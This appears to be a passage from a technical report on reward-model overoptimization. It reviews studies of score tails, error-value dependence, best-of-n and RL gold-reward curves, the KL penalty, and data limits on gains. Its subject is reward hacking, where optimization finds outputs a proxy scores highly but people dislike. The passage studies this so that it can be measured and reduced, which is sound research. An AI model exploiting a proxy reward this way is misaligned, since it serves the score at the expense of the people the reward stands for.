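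The additive picture is reasonable for small variations among ordinary outputs, but much less so under strong optimization. A model that writes more and more persuasively within a length limit has less room for substance, which makes value and error negatively related, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The authors initially expected a theorem similar to theirs to hold if the error had light tails at each level of true value. Their counterexample shows that this condition doesn't make true value grow without limit, and the unequal-noise example shows that it doesn't even prevent a loss.

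Some forms of dependence are harmless. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives a reason to doubt independence, because more ambitious plans have larger effects, so their true value varies more, and they are harder to evaluate, so the error varies more too. Suppose a common factor S, which differs between plans, multiplies both a Gaussian value and an independent Gaussian error, each with mean zero. Among plans with the same S, the expected true value at score u is ρu, where ρ is the reliability. S scales both variances equally, so ρ is the same for every S. The expected true value at score u is therefore also ρu across all plans, and every method that selects on the score alone has a real share of ρ, provided the means are finite. This dependence can give U heavy tails without changing the real share. The damage in the earlier examples came from errors that were larger on worse outputs or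 smaller on the very best ones.

The kind of dependence that real reward models have is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues believe it is often harmful. They found no sign of heavy tails in the reward models they examined, so they attribute the declines in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between error and true value. They suggest that policies optimized for high error may activate features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

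## Tests on language-model reward models

Reward models' scores look light-tailed on ordinary text, and recent measurements find upper tails close to Gaussian. The independence assumption fits the evidence less well, because scores of correct and incorrect answers often differ in spread as well as in average, which would not happen if the error were independent. In experiments with a gold reward, the gold reward often peaks and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. One reason is that a reward model learns from a finite number of comparisons, which contain little information about very rare outputs.

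### Tails of reward-model scores

Kwa and colleagues examined a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model based on Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter one called Starling. Both scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, which Llama 2 7B-chat wrote by continuing strings of five random tokens.

They judged the tails partly by probability plots, which compare the sorted scores with the values expected in a sample of the same size from a reference distribution. The points lie on a straight line if the scores have the reference shape. Against a normal distribution, a heavier upper tail bends the right end of the plot upward. Against an exponential distribution, a lighter tail flattens the curve, while a heavier one makes it steepen without limit.

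Pythia's scores for random strings followed the normal line closely. Starling's scores for Llama's text did too, apart from a longer tail of low scores, and their exponential plot flattened, as expected for a tail lighter than exponential. Starling's scores for random strings had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, but their exponential plot, which contained one outlier, fit either a light or a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result on Llama's text because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than a generator of random tokens.

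They also used the Hill estimator, which measures on a logarithmic scale how far the k highest scores exceed the next one:

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{u_{(i)}}{u_{(k+1)}},$$

where u₍₁₎ is the highest score. If P(U > t) falls like a power law with exponent a, the estimate settles near 1/a over a range of k. For Llama's text it never settled. For random strings it was about 0.20 among the highest scores, which at face value means a power law with exponent 5, though Kwa and colleagues consider it consistent with a light tail.

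Their caution is justified, because the estimate depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which is arbitrary. The top 1 percent of a standard Gaussian gives an estimate of 0.13, and subtracting one from every score raises it to 0.21. Even an estimate that fell to zero wouldn't settle the question, because the same happens for a lognormal variable, whose tail is heavier than exponential, so no upward exponential tilt of it can be normalized.

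A common alternative is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. Adding a constant to every score does not change this fit, but the method needs a lot of data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error of the shape parameter ξ as (1 + ξ)/√m for m scores above the threshold. With 5,000 samples and a threshold at the top 1 percent, the standard error is about 0.13. Beyond this threshold, a Gaussian tail resembles one with ξ = −0.1, and an exponential tail has ξ = 0. This difference is smaller than the standard error, so 5,000 samples are too few to distinguish the two.

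Random samples also miss very rare outputs, so Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring strings with an algorithm that uses the reward model's gradient to choose which tokens to replace. Their best string scored 2.24. Llama assigns it a log-probability of about −1,340 nats, or −10 nats per token, which makes it nearly as improbable as a string of random tokens from Llama's vocabulary. A policy that wrote this string 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 reward units. If the scores of Llama's outputs are Gaussian, threshold selection with the same divergence would gain almost 5 standard deviations. With a heavy tail, rare strings would offer a large gain for a small divergence. The search found no such strings, but it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

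Kwa and colleagues pooled texts with different beginnings, while the theory concerns the distribution of scores for a single prompt. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) came closer to the single-prompt case in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They sampled 5,000 completions of each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem and scored them with a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. On a probability plot, a Gaussian fitted to all the scores had an R² of 0.985 for one partial solution and 0.971 for the other. A Gaussian fitted only to the top 20 percent of scores fit that range better, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999. An exactly exponential tail would reach about 0.98 on the same plot, so the data favor a Gaussian tail, but less strongly than the high R² values suggest.

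The rest of the distribution was often skewed, which affects the choice of σ in the square-root law. Strong tilting moves the policy into the upper tail, so the relevant σ is that of the Gaussian fitted to that tail. A long tail of low scores can make the standard deviation of all the scores larger than this σ.

Papers also define heavy tails differently. The rewards in *Best-of-Tails* (2026) lie between 0 and 1, so they are all light-tailed in the sense used here. The paper applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − U) to get a tail index κ, which measures how many outputs score close to the maximum. It assumes that the probability of scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). Under that assumption, a strong tilt brings the mean reward to within about β/κ of the maximum.

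### From scores to errors

These measurements are of the proxy reward U, but the theory depends on the tail of the error X. If the true value V and the error X are independent, a light-tailed U implies a light-tailed X. Some level v exists that V exceeds at least half of the time, so P(U > t) is at least half of P(X > t − v). The upper tail of X therefore cannot be heavier than that of U.

If V and X are not independent, a light-tailed U does not imply that V and X are light-tailed. Suppose a few outputs cause harm of widely varying size, and the reward model overlooks the harm. V then has a heavy lower tail and X = U − V has a heavy upper tail, while the scores U can still be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they consider it unusual and don't expect it in practice.

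Tasks with checkable answers allow a more direct test because true value has only two levels. If the error is independent of true value, correct and incorrect answers must have the same score distribution, apart from a constant shift. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) compared the two groups for six reward models, using 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generating model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had a larger variance, so the errors were not independent of true value.

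If the scores in both groups are Gaussian, the accuracy of best-of-n first rises with n, because correct responses have the higher average, and eventually falls to zero, because incorrect ones have the larger variance. Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at about

$$n^\star = e^{D^2/2},$$

where D is the gap between the two average scores divided by the gap between the two standard deviations. This number is very sensitive to the standard deviations. If the averages are one unit apart and correct scores have a standard deviation of 1, n* is about 7 when incorrect scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and about 270,000 when it is 1.2.

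The formula also doesn't account for how common wrong responses are. In the earlier example of unequal noise, where 1 percent of outputs are bad, it gives n = 7, but best-of-n doesn't return a bad output half the time until n reaches the tens of thousands.

Yano and colleagues interpret the larger variance as a sign that selection often goes wrong in practice, but the extra variance could come from a long tail of very low scores, since there are many ways to get an answer wrong. Such a tail would not make wrong answers more likely to be selected. Their stopping rule is better evidence that the upper tail matters, at least for some reward models. It fits two Gaussians to the unlabeled scores, estimates n* from them and stops sampling at that number. They tested it on RAMO, the reward model with the most frequent declines, and it beat ordinary best-of-n on the datasets where a larger n had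 reduced accuracy.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the upper end of the scores directly, using 13 reward models, five benchmarks with checkable answers, and 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. One involved a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, like the one whose tails Kwa and colleagues had measured. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32, instead of a random one, lowered the success rate by 16.5 percentage points. A reward model can therefore have light-tailed scores on ordinary text and still make selection worse on a particular kind of task.

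Gui and colleagues also tested which measurements predict where limiting n would improve accuracy. They made each prediction from half of a combination's data and checked it on the other half. The correctness of the top-scoring responses predicted this with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.97. The spread of the upper scores, which requires no correctness labels, did no better than chance.

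The two studies differ on how common failures are, partly because they cover different amounts of optimization. Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of 2.5 nats, and best-of-10,000 has 8.2. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of responses sampled.

Another of their experiments changed only the input format, keeping the reward model and the answers the same. A Tulu reward model scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, first with the question and then with the answer alone. Without the question, accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and fell by 6 percentage points by best-of-256. When a placeholder replaced the question, accuracy did not clearly decline. The missing question therefore cannot fully explain the decline, and the altered chat format probably contributed.

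### Reward as a function of KL divergence

A second kind of test measures the reward as optimization gets stronger. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the proxy reward grew almost linearly with √KL while they trained a language-model assistant. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a bend at small KL divergences.

The square-root law predicts that the mean of Gaussian scores grows linearly in √KL. Near zero KL, the same is true of every distribution with a finite moment generating function, because a weak tilt of strength λ raises the mean by about λσ² and produces a KL divergence of about λ²σ²/2 nats. Linear growth is therefore evidence about the tail only if it continues over several nats.

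For Gaussian scores, the best-of-n gain divided by √KL rises slightly with n, from 1.28 standard deviations at n = 2 to 1.35 at n = 65,536. The proxy curves of Gao and colleagues bent slightly the other way, and a straight line did not fit them well. An upper tail a little thinner than Gaussian would explain this, and would also match the longer lower tail that Kwa and colleagues saw in Starling's scores for Llama's text.

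The gold reward in these experiments came from a model with 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of the labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the gold reward.

One sample question asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 the answer described a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold reward is thus also a proxy, and these experiments measure only one model's errors relative to another.

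With d = √KL, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward by

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" calls the coefficients α and β, but in this report β is the penalty coefficient. The coefficients have different values for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of 6 nats) and then confirmed at n = 60,000 (10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula cannot be exact near zero KL divergence, where its slope is infinite.

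Under best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and would return to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and would return to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. An independent Gaussian error would give b = 0 and no peak.

Gao and colleagues interpret the linear term as the effect of noise. Proxy reward grows roughly linearly in d, so they attribute the difference between its slope and a to regressional Goodhart. However, this difference depends on the proxy's units, and they rescaled their proxies after training. A calibrated proxy would show no difference even if its predictions were poor. The coefficient a is easier to interpret because it does not depend on the proxy's units.

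They attribute the decline, measured by b, mainly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of a proxy on unfamiliar outputs. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favor length and keeps favoring it where extra length no longer helps. The coefficient b fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, and they interpret this as a steady improvement in robustness. Their explanation is compatible with Kwa and colleagues' explanation that error and true value are dependent, since the error of a proxy that is inaccurate on unfamiliar outputs depends on the kind of output.

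If the decline comes from unfamiliar outputs, labeling fresh outputs during training should reduce it. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of k rounds of training, each with a new reward model and covering a distance d/k. If distances add up and the coefficients stay the same in every round, the final gold reward is higher by b·d·log k than after a single round. New labels would then offset part of the decline but would not reduce the loss from ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

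### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-n because each of its steps starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-n always draws from the reference policy, so its divergence grows only like log n. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly two methods optimize.

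They also tested the KL penalty, which increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that divergence. In their runs, the penalty affected gold reward in much the same way as stopping training early. They therefore set it to zero in their other experiments, though they warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

This result is hard to reconcile with an independent Gaussian error. With such an error, if a method selects on the score alone, any extra proxy gain should contain the same fraction of true value as the rest of the gain. Policies with a higher proxy reward at the same divergence should therefore also have had a higher gold reward, but the additional gain appears to have been entirely error. PPO, the algorithm used in these runs, also limits how far the policy can move in one update. Gao and colleagues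 could not explain why this implicit limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

Reward models of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not raise the gold reward, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did. Gao and colleagues could not find a formula for how the coefficients a and b depend on the amount of data, a question that later work took up.

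### How much gain the preference data can support

Aouad and colleagues approach the question with the selection model behind the data-based ceiling on true value given earlier. In that model, responses have independent Gaussian values with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each is admissible for a given prompt with probability p, and the developer fixes the M pairs before seeing any values. At an average KL divergence of K, the ceiling on the gain in true value is

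$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit is the square-root law. For the second, note that a response outside the M pairs has expected value μ whatever the labels say. The policy's gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of Z, the largest amount by which an admissible response from the pairs exceeds μ, or zero if none does. There are on average at most 2pM such responses. For any t > 0, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t·excess) over these responses, so

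$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Since exp(t·E[Z]) is at most E[exp(tZ)], taking logarithms and choosing the best t gives the bound. The bound applies no matter how the developer fits a reward model to the labels.

To show how close a policy can come to the upper bound, Aouad and colleagues also use the M comparisons to fully rank a set of about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. When K and p√M are both large, the resulting gain is close to σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by their number of wins gives the same result in the limit.

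For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 775 responses completely. If all 775 are admissible, the best one is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the upper bound is 5.2. A knockout tournament could find the best of 300,001 responses with the same number of exact comparisons, but the model does not allow this because it fixes the pairs in advance, and the pairs in later rounds of a tournament depend on earlier results.

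Aouad and colleagues used a Nemotron reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as the proxies. The full training set had 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and they increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then optimized each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of n. They repeated this with exponential tilting of the same responses, varying the tilt strength instead of n.

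For each combination of model size, labels and method, they fitted a curve of the form c₀ + c₁f(M) to the peak gold rewards of ten proxies. The table gives R² for three choices of f in seven of the ten combinations.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | exact | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
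| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

√(log M) also fit best in the other three combinations, all with exact labels. Its R² was 0.989 for the 1.7B proxy under both methods and 0.972 for the 4B proxy under best-of-n. The abstract's range of 97 to 99 percent therefore covers only the results with exact labels. In the noisy runs, about a third of the labels differed from the exact ones, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that the predicted pattern needs more data to appear with noisy labels.

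The experiment clearly rules out growth like √M but hardly separates √(log M) from log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a curve proportional to √(log M) departs from a straight line in log M by at most 4 percent of its total rise. For the smallest proxy, neither formula predicted the gold reward significantly better. With exact labels, √(log M) was significantly better for the two larger proxies. The formulas also differ only modestly when extrapolated to a thousand times more data, where √(log M) predicts a further gain 0.85 times as large as the one between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and log M predicts 1.11 times.

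The fits also don't test most of the theory's assumptions. The two free coefficients absorb σ and the starting level, so the experiment tests the shape of the curve but not the size of the gain. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were not exactly Gaussian, since all the distributions had a longer tail on the low side.

The model's most important simplification is to treat the responses' values as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about any others. Under this assumption, there would be no gain on new prompts unless their responses also appeared in the training pairs. The proxies did improve the gold reward on new prompts, because reward models generalize from one text to another. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a rough measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts. The model's "responses" are therefore better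 understood as kinds of response, and nobody has measured how many kinds a given dataset covers.

### Independent noise and rare outputs

The data limit conflicts with the assumption of independent Gaussian noise under strong optimization. Under that assumption, the expected true value rises with the score at the same slope ρ everywhere, even at scores that the reference policy reaches once in a billion outputs. The proxy would have to remain equally informative among ever rarer outputs, but a finite set of comparisons contains few or none of them.

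We can calculate where the two models become incompatible. With independent Gaussian noise, the true gain at K nats is √ρ·σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of true value. This exceeds the data limit once

$$K > \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{\rho}.$$

With 300,000 comparisons, p = 0.01 and a reliability of 0.5, the threshold is about 17 nats. If the selection model is right, no proxy trained on these data can behave like true value plus independent Gaussian noise beyond that divergence, even if it does at smaller ones. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the threshold by only 4.6 nats.

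The bound explains why gains level off but does not predict a decline. If a proxy gave every unfamiliar response the average value μ, gains would level off at the limit of its data, because further optimization would have no remaining score differences to exploit. Trained reward models instead extrapolate and give some unfamiliar responses very high scores, and strong optimization finds those responses whether or not they are good.
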